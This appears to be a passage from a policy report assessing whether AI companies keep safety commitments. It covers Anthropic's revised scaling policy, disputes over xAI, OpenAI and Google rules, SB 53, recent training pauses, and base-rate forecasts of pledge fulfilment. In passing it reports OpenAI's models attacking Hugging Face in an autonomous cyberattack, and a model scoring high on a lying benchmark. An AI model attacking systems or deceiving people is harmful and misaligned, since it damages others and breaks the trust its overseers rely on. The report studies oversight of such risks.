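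But there is only one case of each kind of deadline. If companies met every kind two-thirds of the time, which is Anthropic's rate at best, the chance of meeting both would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 44 percent. This result would therefore be unremarkable even if the kind of deadline made no difference.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. Appointing a director within a year is much easier than redesigning a company's security, and OpenAI could decide for itself what counted as a research intern. But some safety goals were also easy, and even easy tasks can be finished late. xAI took about six months to finish a safety framework it had promised within three.

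A fairer test would compare similar tasks, such as a report that a company has to publish by law and one that it has only promised. OpenAI's annual report to the public and Anthropic's policy proposals are close to such a pair, but they come from different companies, and only the proposals had an exact deadline.

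## Conditional safety commitments and their revision

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training and releasing more capable AI models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, having never announced a stop under it. That November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety, and cited no rule that required the delay. OpenAI, Google and xAI still have conditional rules, but a watchdog group says each has released a model without following its own rules.

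A conditional commitment has no deadline, so to judge whether a company kept it, outsiders have to find out whether the condition was ever met, who decided that it was, and whether the company had changed the wording by then.

### How a conditional commitment works

Suppose a company promises that if one of its models can help a biology student make a dangerous virus, it will not release the model until its filters block nearly all requests for such help. The promise has a threshold, a test, a required safeguard and a halt. The company can escape the consequences at any of these points without missing a date:

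| Part | In the invented example | How the company could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can help a biology student make the virus | Count only help that covers every step |
| Test | Students attempt parts of the work with the model's help | Decide that the test doesn't apply to a model sold for coding |
| Safeguard | Filters block nearly all such requests | Require them to block only most requests |
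| Halt | No release until the filters work | Delete this rule before any model reaches the threshold |

Some of these changes can be reasonable, because companies wrote their first thresholds for abilities that no model had yet, and later evidence may show that a threshold was too low. But the company usually runs the test, interprets the result and bears the cost of a halt, so it has a reason to find that its model is still some way below the threshold.

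A conditional commitment is open until its condition arises, just as a dated pledge is open until its deadline. If the company withdraws the commitment before then, it counts as dropped. If withdrawn commitments were left out of the count, a company could keep a perfect record by deleting each one just before it applied.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), an analysis published by the research organization GovAI. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't meet the next level's requirements before its models reached the matching capabilities. The only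 exception was an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

The second version, in October 2024, kept the promise to pause but changed many of the terms around it. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the main revisions. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards under the first version, but only more testing and faster preparation under the second. Anthropic made this change because it had concluded that the levels of this ability it first had in mind did not call for the stricter safeguards. It also extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six.

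Other changes made the policy more demanding. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research. It also now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, whereas before it only had to run tests chosen in advance.

The most important change was to the exception, which now let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then urge the US government to regulate. This change made the promise to pause depend on what competitors did, 16 months before Anthropic dropped the promise.

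In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that its newest model would be of little use to novices trying to make chemical or biological weapons, so it acted on the policy and turned on the third level of safeguards, including the filters later tested under its red-teaming goal. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy, because the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities.

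### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments include keeping its existing safeguards. Two earlier commitments became recommendations for the industry. One is security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, and the other is that a developer should have a strong argument that its most capable models won't cause a catastrophe.

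Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

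Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic also admits that it will often know too little about competitors to tell whether either situation applies.

Anthropic replaced the pause with its roadmap of dated goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover publicly released models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. In them, Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If the argument relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway, the board and an independent trust that helps govern the company must approve the report. An outside reviewer is mandatory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

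### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic's official reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

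Karnofsky's main argument is that the old policy was damaging Anthropic's own judgment. The policy's next level was widely understood to require protection against attacks backed by foreign governments. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the capabilities that would trigger it within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection that fast without halting development, possibly for years. He said this prospect created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

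He also argues that a target helps a company only if it is achievable. The filters against weapons requests were difficult but possible, so staff worked hard on them. The next level's goals seemed so remote that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

Finally, Karnofsky expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic turned on the stricter safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high. A company that paused alone during such a period might look alarmist and lose customers and investors to its competitors. He thinks pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but that nobody can specify those circumstances well enough in advance to promise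 a pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. As they describe it, Anthropic could have honored the promise and fallen behind, left it in place and then used the exception, or dropped it openly and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to play down how much risk its models added. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

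### The case against

Critics who accept nearly all of this can still object that the promise's main weakness was foreseeable. Competition between AI companies was well known in 2023, and Karnofsky himself does not regard the lack of strong regulation as a recent discovery. Anthropic benefited from the promise for more than two years, then withdrew it when its own leaders expected that it might soon apply, which is a clear case of time inconsistency. As Gallagher notes, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety rules that reduced their returns.

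Anthropic also let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting the common impression that the pause was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anyone who joined the company or opposed stricter laws because of the promise relied on a pause that Anthropic did not expect to carry out alone.

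The pressure on Anthropic's tests doesn't have to lead to weaker consequences, either. Anthropic could have kept the halt and given the decision about thresholds to people with no stake in the result. A pause would also have been a more credible warning to governments than a report, because a company that gives up revenue over a model it thinks is dangerous is easier to believe than one that publishes the same concern and releases the model anyway.

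If each company will stop only when the others do, none has to stop first. Williams and Freund worry that competitors will copy the weaker promise without the added reports. They also point out that Anthropic could have made undemanding commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its roadmap goals.

The strongest reply to the critics is that the work done in May 2025 suggests the old promise did some good before Anthropic withdrew it. Changing the promise openly is also better than quietly making an exception. But neither point explains why Anthropic presented the pause so firmly at first, and people judging its next conditional promise have good reason to ask whether it could keep that promise on its own.

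### Four companies in retreat

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now made the promise depend on what competitors did.

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Its staff collected public documents and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026, and five of the companies answered a survey. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area from A to F. The experts chose their own weights, and the index publishes only the averages. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

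Of the nine companies, the four that weakened their commitments had promised the most. They also received the four best grades for their safety frameworks, from B- for Anthropic to C- for Meta. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had no full safety framework, so they had much less to weaken. Four in nine would therefore be a misleading failure rate. Judging companies only by broken promises would rank the four that retreated below companies that never made any.

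The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, so it already has a position on how much these promises matter. But anyone can confirm Anthropic's retreat by comparing the versions of its policy.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development in 2026. But they would slow or pause only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None specified what would start or end such a pause.

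### Three disputes over rules still in force

The Midas Project, which also graded the Seoul frameworks, keeps a public record of cases where it thinks AI companies broke their own safety rules. Gallagher describes three of these for the group.

xAI's case is the simplest because its rule contained a number. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent. The company replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

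xAI had adopted the limit to reduce the risk of losing control of its models. That risk is relevant to coding models because they often act for long stretches with little supervision, even if programmers care less about a tool's general honesty than people asking it for advice. An exemption that a company announces only after a model fails is also hard to tell from a decision to ignore the rule. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, one point inside the limit.

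OpenAI and the Midas Project disagree about what one of OpenAI's safety rules required. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argues that this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text.

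OpenAI's interpretation is also a problem because it applies the safeguard only once a model is capable of long-range independence, which the company said it had no robust way to measure. OpenAI may therefore never have to declare that the condition has been met.

Google's case is the weakest of the three. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

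If Google did those evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise. But its first answer implied that no new evaluations were necessary, which seems inconsistent with its second. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects, but has not proved, that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model.

Nobody outside these companies had the authority to settle any of the disputes before the model came out. Because the Midas Project looks for violations, its cases don't show how often companies interpret their own rules this way.

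### California's SB 53

California has made some of these promises enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity.

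The law largely lets each company decide what its framework contains. The policy writer Dean Ball considers this a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to set good technical standards. But as with other promises, legal risk gives companies a reason to be vague.

Anthropic endorsed the bill but did not use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with it. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which, according to Gallagher, defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards. There are ordinary reasons to have two documents, since the voluntary policy covers a different set of risks and Anthropic wants to revise it freely. But having two also let Anthropic drop the pause in February without changing the document it had written for the law.

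OpenAI published its own document for the law, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, all released after May, contained no tiers.

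OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work and that the new document explained how that work matched legal requirements. OpenAI had evaluated the models under the older framework and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so those results can't substitute for one. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but that would be a defense only if its framework did not also promise to publish them.

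The complaint is an accusation, not a ruling. Even if OpenAI lost on three counts, the maximum fine would be $3 million. That is about an hour of its revenue, which was $6.7 billion in the three months to June, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026). A ruling against OpenAI could still hurt it more than the fine, for example by damaging its standing with governments that buy its products.

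### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Companies do sometimes slow down. In early August 2026, OpenAI stopped some internal work on its then-unreleased model Astra after finding that it was much better at cybersecurity tasks than its predecessors (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

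OpenAI had paused for two weeks reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Sam Altman said OpenAI would cooperate on shared standards but "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

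The slowdown had drawbacks for OpenAI. Liu reports that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored, and that Altman expected delays to later releases, though not to the next one. OpenAI's investors were already disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's.

At the start of September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). It released the model that month but planned to restrict its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

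This is close to how a conditional commitment is meant to work. OpenAI tested the model, declared that it had reached a threshold, added safeguards and held back some of its work in the meantime. But the attack on Hugging Face may have influenced the company's response as much as the framework did. Outsiders also had to take the company's word that the new safeguards were good enough. Some skeptics quoted by Liu suggested that a company could use a safety pause to hide a training run that was going badly.

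### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back its own work in several ways. One was a six-week delay to training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage, from November to January for its next model. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models until it improved the filters that catch misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the filters were not yet good enough for more capable models. The release pause has no stated length, though some headlines merged it with the six-week training delay.

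Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

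He called a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead over its nearest competitor would lose half of it. Moving more than 100 people away from building models is also a large sacrifice, and harder to fake than a statement of concern.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the news, less than two weeks after they began trading, so investors did not treat the news as a loss. Other news may have contributed, and a share price can't measure what the delay will eventually cost. The company was also under pressure. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it. If a delay improves a company's reputation, it may cost the company much less than the lost weeks suggest.

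The delay may also be small compared with Anthropic's recent speedup. The evaluation group METR had recently estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old pace.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision to delay, and he did not present it as the result of a threshold. The decision is therefore evidence that Anthropic will accept some delay for safety, but not that it will follow an inconvenient rule. Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself and can extend it in January if it isn't satisfied. Outsiders can't easily see when pretraining begins, although the independent evaluators now working inside the company may be able to.

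*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) comes closest to the old promise in a parenthetical remark. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This conditional commitment has no threshold or test except Anthropic's own opinion. But he also proposed a law that would block companies from training or releasing models past certain thresholds until their safeguards had improved. This is essentially the rule Anthropic dropped in February, applied to its competitors as well, and the company's argument about collective action implies that it should support such a law.

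### The scores

These commitments have no deadlines, so the table shows whether the condition arose instead.

| Commitment | Did the condition arise? | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stricter safeguards for models that might help novices make weapons | Yes, as a precaution, in May 2025 | Turned on the safeguards | Kept, by its own account |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | It never announced that it had | Withdrew the promise in February 2026, except in two situations | Dropped (arguably narrowed) |
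| xAI: release no model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK | Yes, in August 2025 | Released a coding model that scored 71.9% | Narrowed, by exempting the model |
| OpenAI: added safeguards for a model rated High for cybersecurity | Disputed | Released GPT-5.3-Codex under a narrow reading of the rule | Narrowed (OpenAI disagrees) |
| Google: new evaluations after a material increase in performance | Yes, in February 2026 | Said it had done them, but pointed to the older model's published results | No outcome reported |
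| OpenAI: stricter safeguards for a model at the Critical cyber threshold | Yes, in August or September 2026 | Slowed training and restricted access | Kept, by its own account |
| OpenAI: risk tiers under SB 53 (legal duty) | Yes, at each release since May 2026 | Published no tiers for three releases | Disputed |

Anthropic's six-week delay is left out because it did not follow from any earlier commitment. It is a new dated pledge not to begin pretraining the company's next model before January 2027, and its outcome is not yet known.

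## Estimating the chance that an AI pledge will be kept

Technology companies kept 6 of the 15 dated pledges scored individually in the earlier tables. That suggests roughly a 40 percent chance that a company will keep its next pledge on time, but many of the 15 were included because they are famous. Studies in other fields that counted every pledge have found both much higher and much lower rates. The estimate for a particular AI pledge also depends on how hard the task is. Hiring an auditor within four weeks, as six AI companies have promised to do, is much easier than changing how a browser handles advertising.

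### Counts that include every pledge

The most careful full count covers climate targets. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 and had reported these targets to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data. To exclude minor promises, the study counted only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought.

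Of the 1,041 companies, 633 (60.8 percent) achieved their targets and 88 (8.5 percent) failed. The other 320 (30.7 percent) had targets that "disappeared", meaning the company stopped reporting on the target without having met it. Information technology companies did slightly better than average, with 68 of 102 achieving their targets.

The success rate depends heavily on how the 320 companies that disclosed no result are counted. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that around 12 percent of the companies that disclosed a result had failed, which implies that 88 percent succeeded. When the silent companies are included, only 61 percent are known to have succeeded. Jiang and colleagues used disclosed emissions to check some of the silent companies, and found that 63.2 percent of those with absolute targets (a fixed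 cut, not a cut per unit of output) would have missed them. If the same was true of all 320, about 118 met their targets without saying so, and the true success rate was 72 percent. Silence was therefore a sign of failure, but more than a third of the silent companies may have succeeded.

These figures rely on companies' own reports, and companies that set 2020 targets already had better environmental records than others. The scoring also leniently counted a company as a success if it achieved one target but stopped reporting on another.

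Another full count covers promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Animal welfare groups have persuaded more than 2,700 companies to make this pledge, most commonly with a 2025 deadline. In August 2025, Sarfas reported in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due by the end of 2024, and wrote that this record "bodes well" for hens.

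The next count was much lower. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* reports that by February 2026, companies had fulfilled only 64 percent of the pledges due by the end of 2025. This figure includes the earlier pledges, so the rate for the more than 1,000 that came due in 2025 must have been below 64 percent.

Timing explains part of the drop. The counts include pledges that companies fulfilled late, and companies with 2025 deadlines had had only weeks or months past those deadlines to do so. But many companies had also retreated. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) describes how Walmart, Kroger and Target backtracked, while Albertsons and Marriott quietly removed their promises to reach 100 percent. Companies that expected an easy switch may also have chosen earlier dates, leaving the harder cases for 2025. Using the 92 percent as a base rate for the 2025 pledges would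 have been far too optimistic, even though that figure came from a full count.

Similar companies can also keep different promises at very different rates. The Better Chicken Commitment sets five requirements for chickens raised for meat, including more space and slower-growing breeds. Faunalytics reports that companies had fulfilled 6 percent of the pledges due by 2025, and that 76 percent of the companies had published nothing about their progress.

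### Pooling the earlier tables

The table below combines technology companies' pledges whose first deadline has passed. It leaves out promises without a deadline, conditional commitments, legal duties and predictions. It also leaves out Anthropic's red-teaming goal, which the company met before it was due. It includes Microsoft's promise to retire the last part of its old email login, because the company has already missed the first deadline, although the promise is still open.

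| Pledges | Number | Kept on time | Deadlines set | Deadlines met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Facebook: privacy | 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Microsoft: email logins | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Platforms: hate speech reviews and election labels | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Google: report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic: roadmap goals | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 6 | 23 | 8 |

These 15 pledges are a chosen sample, so their success rate shouldn't be taken as the industry's. They include all six Anthropic goals that had come due, but the other nine are mostly well-known cases. Anthropic also graded itself and accounts for four of the six successes. The other companies kept two of their nine pledges on time.

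Three pledges are left out of the count because they have so many signers that they would dominate the result. Adding the 16 Seoul signers, nine of which published a safety framework on time, raises the share kept to 15 of 31, or 48 percent. Also adding the first 68 signers of the US software security pledge would put the share anywhere from 21 to 84 percent, depending on how many of the companies that reported nothing kept the pledge. The third, the AI Elections Accord, had 27 signers, and outsiders can't tell which of them kept it.

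### From a tally to a probability

A raw percentage is a poor forecast when there are few cases. If a company has missed all four of its deadlines, its success rate is zero, but it might still meet the fifth. A standard correction is:

estimated chance = (k + a) / (n + a + b)

Here companies kept k of n past pledges. The numbers a and b represent the forecaster's prior, meaning what they believed before seeing this record. They work like imaginary earlier pledges, a of them kept and b missed. Setting both to 1 treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely beforehand. For the company that kept none of its four pledges, the estimate is then 1/6, or about 17 percent.

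| Tally | Kept or met | Raw share | Estimate with a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5 of 20 | 25% | 27% |
| Pooled, by pledge | 6 of 15 | 40% | 41% |
| Pooled, by deadline | 8 of 23 | 35% | 36% |
| Pooled by pledge, with the Seoul signers | 15 of 31 | 48% | 48% |

The 41 percent is the better starting point for a new promise, and the 36 percent for whatever date a company is currently giving.

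A forecaster who thinks the emissions study is relevant can build it into the prior. The success rate in that study was about 60 percent, so giving it the weight of ten pledges means setting a to 6 and b to 4. The estimate by pledge then rises to (6 + 6) / (15 + 10), or 48 percent. The forecaster has to judge how much weight the study deserves, and with only 15 pledges in the tally, that judgment noticeably affects the estimate.

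The small sample also leaves a wide margin of error. With 6 of 15 pledges kept, and starting from no opinion, the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being between about 20 and 65 percent. This range assumes that the 15 pledges are typical, which they are not.

### If the tally is missing successes

People remember broken promises, so the nine well-known cases probably under-record kept ones. Suppose that all the failures of this kind are in the table but only some of the successes are. The two successes among those nine pledges then stand for a larger number:

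| Share of successes recorded | Corrected tally | Estimate with a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 of 15 | 41% |
| Half | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| A quarter | 12 of 21 | 57% |
| A tenth | 24 of 33 | 71% |

The result for Anthropic's goals is the same in every row because none of the goals that were due are missing. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, so the correction mostly shows how much the 41 percent could change.

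The table may be missing failures too. Jiang and colleagues found news coverage of only 3 of the 88 companies that failed (3 percent), compared with 48 of the 633 that succeeded (8 percent). Twelve of the successful companies had issued press releases, but none of the failed ones had. If technology companies' smaller failures go unnoticed in the same way, and the table includes only half of the failures outside Anthropic, the tally becomes 6 of 22 and the estimate falls to 29 percent.

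### How late a late pledge will be

Some overdue pledges are still unfinished. Leaving them out makes delays look too short, because the pledges with the longest delays are the most likely to be unfinished.

The Kaplan–Meier method can estimate the chance that a late pledge is still undelivered after a year, even when some pledges have been overdue for less time. It counts each open pledge for as long as it has been observed, then drops it from the calculation. Suppose ten pledges miss their deadlines and companies deliver four of them within six months. Two of the other six are only six months overdue today, so they drop out at that point. Companies deliver one of the remaining four in the following six months. Multiplying the share undelivered after six months (6/10) by the share of those last four still undelivered after 12 months (3/4) gives an estimate of 45 percent.

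The calculation assumes that companies will finish the open pledges about as quickly as the others. That is wrong for dropped pledges, which should stay in the calculation as never delivered.

The nine missed pledges in the pooled table, together with xAI's late safety framework, make ten real cases:

| Missed pledge | Delay |
|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro report | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic: first phase of secure research environment | 4.5 months |
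| xAI: safety framework | 6 months |
| Platforms: hate speech reviews | About 12 months |
| Facebook: Clear History | About 15 months |
| Microsoft: main email login shut-off | About 27 months |
| Microsoft: rest of the email login shut-off | At least 21 months, still open |
| Google: cookies; Google: IP Protection; Anthropic: constitution goal | Never delivered in full |

Companies delivered half of these pledges within 15 months of the deadline. The six finished pledges were about 11 months late on average, but that average excludes the four unfinished ones.

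Delays can be much longer in other industries. Bollard and Buckland report that the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize postponed its cage-free deadline by seven years. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaign press release, names ten international companies that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 and have not confirmed doing so in Asia. Sodexo has extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries. Unilever reports 100 percent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America but only 7 percent in Asia and Oceania in 2023, and says it will give up the worldwide goal, which makes its pledge abandoned rather than late.

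### Six auditors by 31 December

If each of the six companies that signed the September agreement has an 80 percent chance of hiring an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and their results are independent, the chance that all six succeed is 0.8^6, or about 26 percent. Most likely, one or two companies would miss the date, even though each company would probably meet it.

But the results are unlikely to be independent. The companies agreed to the same text at the same meeting, may be negotiating with the same few auditors, and face the same pressure from the White House. If that pressure faded, several might miss the date.

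A simple model has two possible situations. In the favorable one, which has a 75 percent chance, each company has a 95 percent chance of hiring an auditor in time. In the unfavorable one, each has only a 35 percent chance. The overall chance for any one company is still 80 percent (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35), but the chance for all six is now 55 percent:

| Relationship between the companies | All six succeed | All six fail |
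|---|---|---|
| Independent | 26% | Less than 0.01% |
| Partly dependent, as in the model | 55% | 2% |
| Completely dependent | 80% | 20% |

Correlation makes both complete success and complete failure more likely. It also reduces how much a forecaster can learn from the result. In this model, six companies provide about as much information as two independent ones. If a forecaster starts at 80 percent, with a = 4 and b = 1, and all six companies hire auditors on time, counting them as six separate successes would raise the estimate for the next similar promise to 10/11, or 91 percent, while counting them as two would raise it to 6/7, or 86 percent.

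The forecast should also specify what counts as success, because a company could hire an auditor in December and not announce it until February. If each company has an 80 percent chance of hiring an auditor, and those that do have a 90 percent chance of confirming it by the deadline, each has a 72 percent chance of a confirmed success. If the companies' outcomes are independent, the chance of six confirmed successes is 14 percent.

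### Adjusting the estimate

The 80 percent was an assumption, about twice the base rate of 41 percent. Whether it is reasonable depends on how this pledge differs from the typical one in the table.

The base rate is easier to adjust when expressed as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A base rate of 41 percent (7/17) equals odds of 7 to 10, or 0.7. A feature that makes success more likely multiplies the odds by more than 1.

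| Feature | Evidence | The auditor promise | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls delivery | On time in 6 of 12 cases where the company could deliver alone, and 0 of 3 where it needed outsiders | Mostly the company, though an auditor has to agree | 1.4 |
| Document or result | On time for 3 of 5 documents and plans, and 3 of 10 other pledges | An appointment, which is closer to a document | 1.9 |
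| Cost | No usable count | Small compared with these companies' revenue | 1.5 |
| Legal backing | Only one technology case, which the company met | None so far | 1 |

The first two multipliers come from applying the same formula to the smaller tallies. For example, 6 of 12 gives an estimate of 7/14. Those are even odds, 1.4 times the odds for the whole table. The third multiplier is a guess. Multiplying everything together gives odds of about 2.8, or a 74 percent chance.

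This calculation counts some evidence twice. The three documents and plans that companies finished on time, all Anthropic's, also appear among the pledges a company could deliver alone. Leaving out the multiplier for control lowers the estimate to 67 percent. But the table has no multiplier for short deadlines, and companies met three of the four pledges that gave them about six weeks or less. The companies' own history is another check. Five of the six also signed the Seoul commitments, and four of those five published a framework on time, which gives an estimate of 5/7, or 71 percent. However, three of those four had published one before they signed.

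An 80 percent chance is therefore plausible but a little optimistic, and anything from 65 to 90 percent would be defensible. This uncertainty matters much more for the group than for any one company. If the companies' outcomes are independent, the chance that all six succeed is 8 percent at the low end of the range and 53 percent at the high end.

The guess about cost is especially doubtful. Faunalytics cites estimates that cage-free housing costs at least 8 to 19 percent more than cages, and that meeting the Better Chicken Commitment raises the cost of chicken by 6 to 22 percent. Despite these similar costs, companies fulfilled 64 percent of cage-free pledges and 6 percent of chicken pledges. The chicken pledge has five parts instead of one, and campaigners have worked on it for less time. Jiang and colleagues also found that more ambitious emissions targets were no more likely to fail,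 although success was less common in energy and materials, where cutting emissions tends to be harder.

The number of parts in a pledge matters for the AI companies too, because each made five promises with deadlines in December or January. If a company had an 80 percent chance of keeping each promise, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 33 percent chance of keeping all five.

Legal backing would probably help more than anything else in the table. Kroger sells only cage-free eggs in the seven US states that ban the sale of caged eggs, but it still sells eggs from caged hens elsewhere, despite its pledge. Bollard and Buckland, who work for a foundation that funds animal welfare campaigns, use this comparison to argue that Kroger could have kept its promise everywhere. The comparison is also good evidence that a law can get a company to make a change that its own pledge did not.

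The law has to require the result, though, not just disclosure. Companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure met their emissions targets less often, mainly because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to let a target disappear than to miss it, or that reports of success are less reliable where disclosure isn't mandatory.

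The auditor promise is still voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the September agreement legal force. Companies that expect a law have a reason to show that one is unnecessary, which might justify a multiplier slightly above 1.

### Does the older record apply to AI companies?

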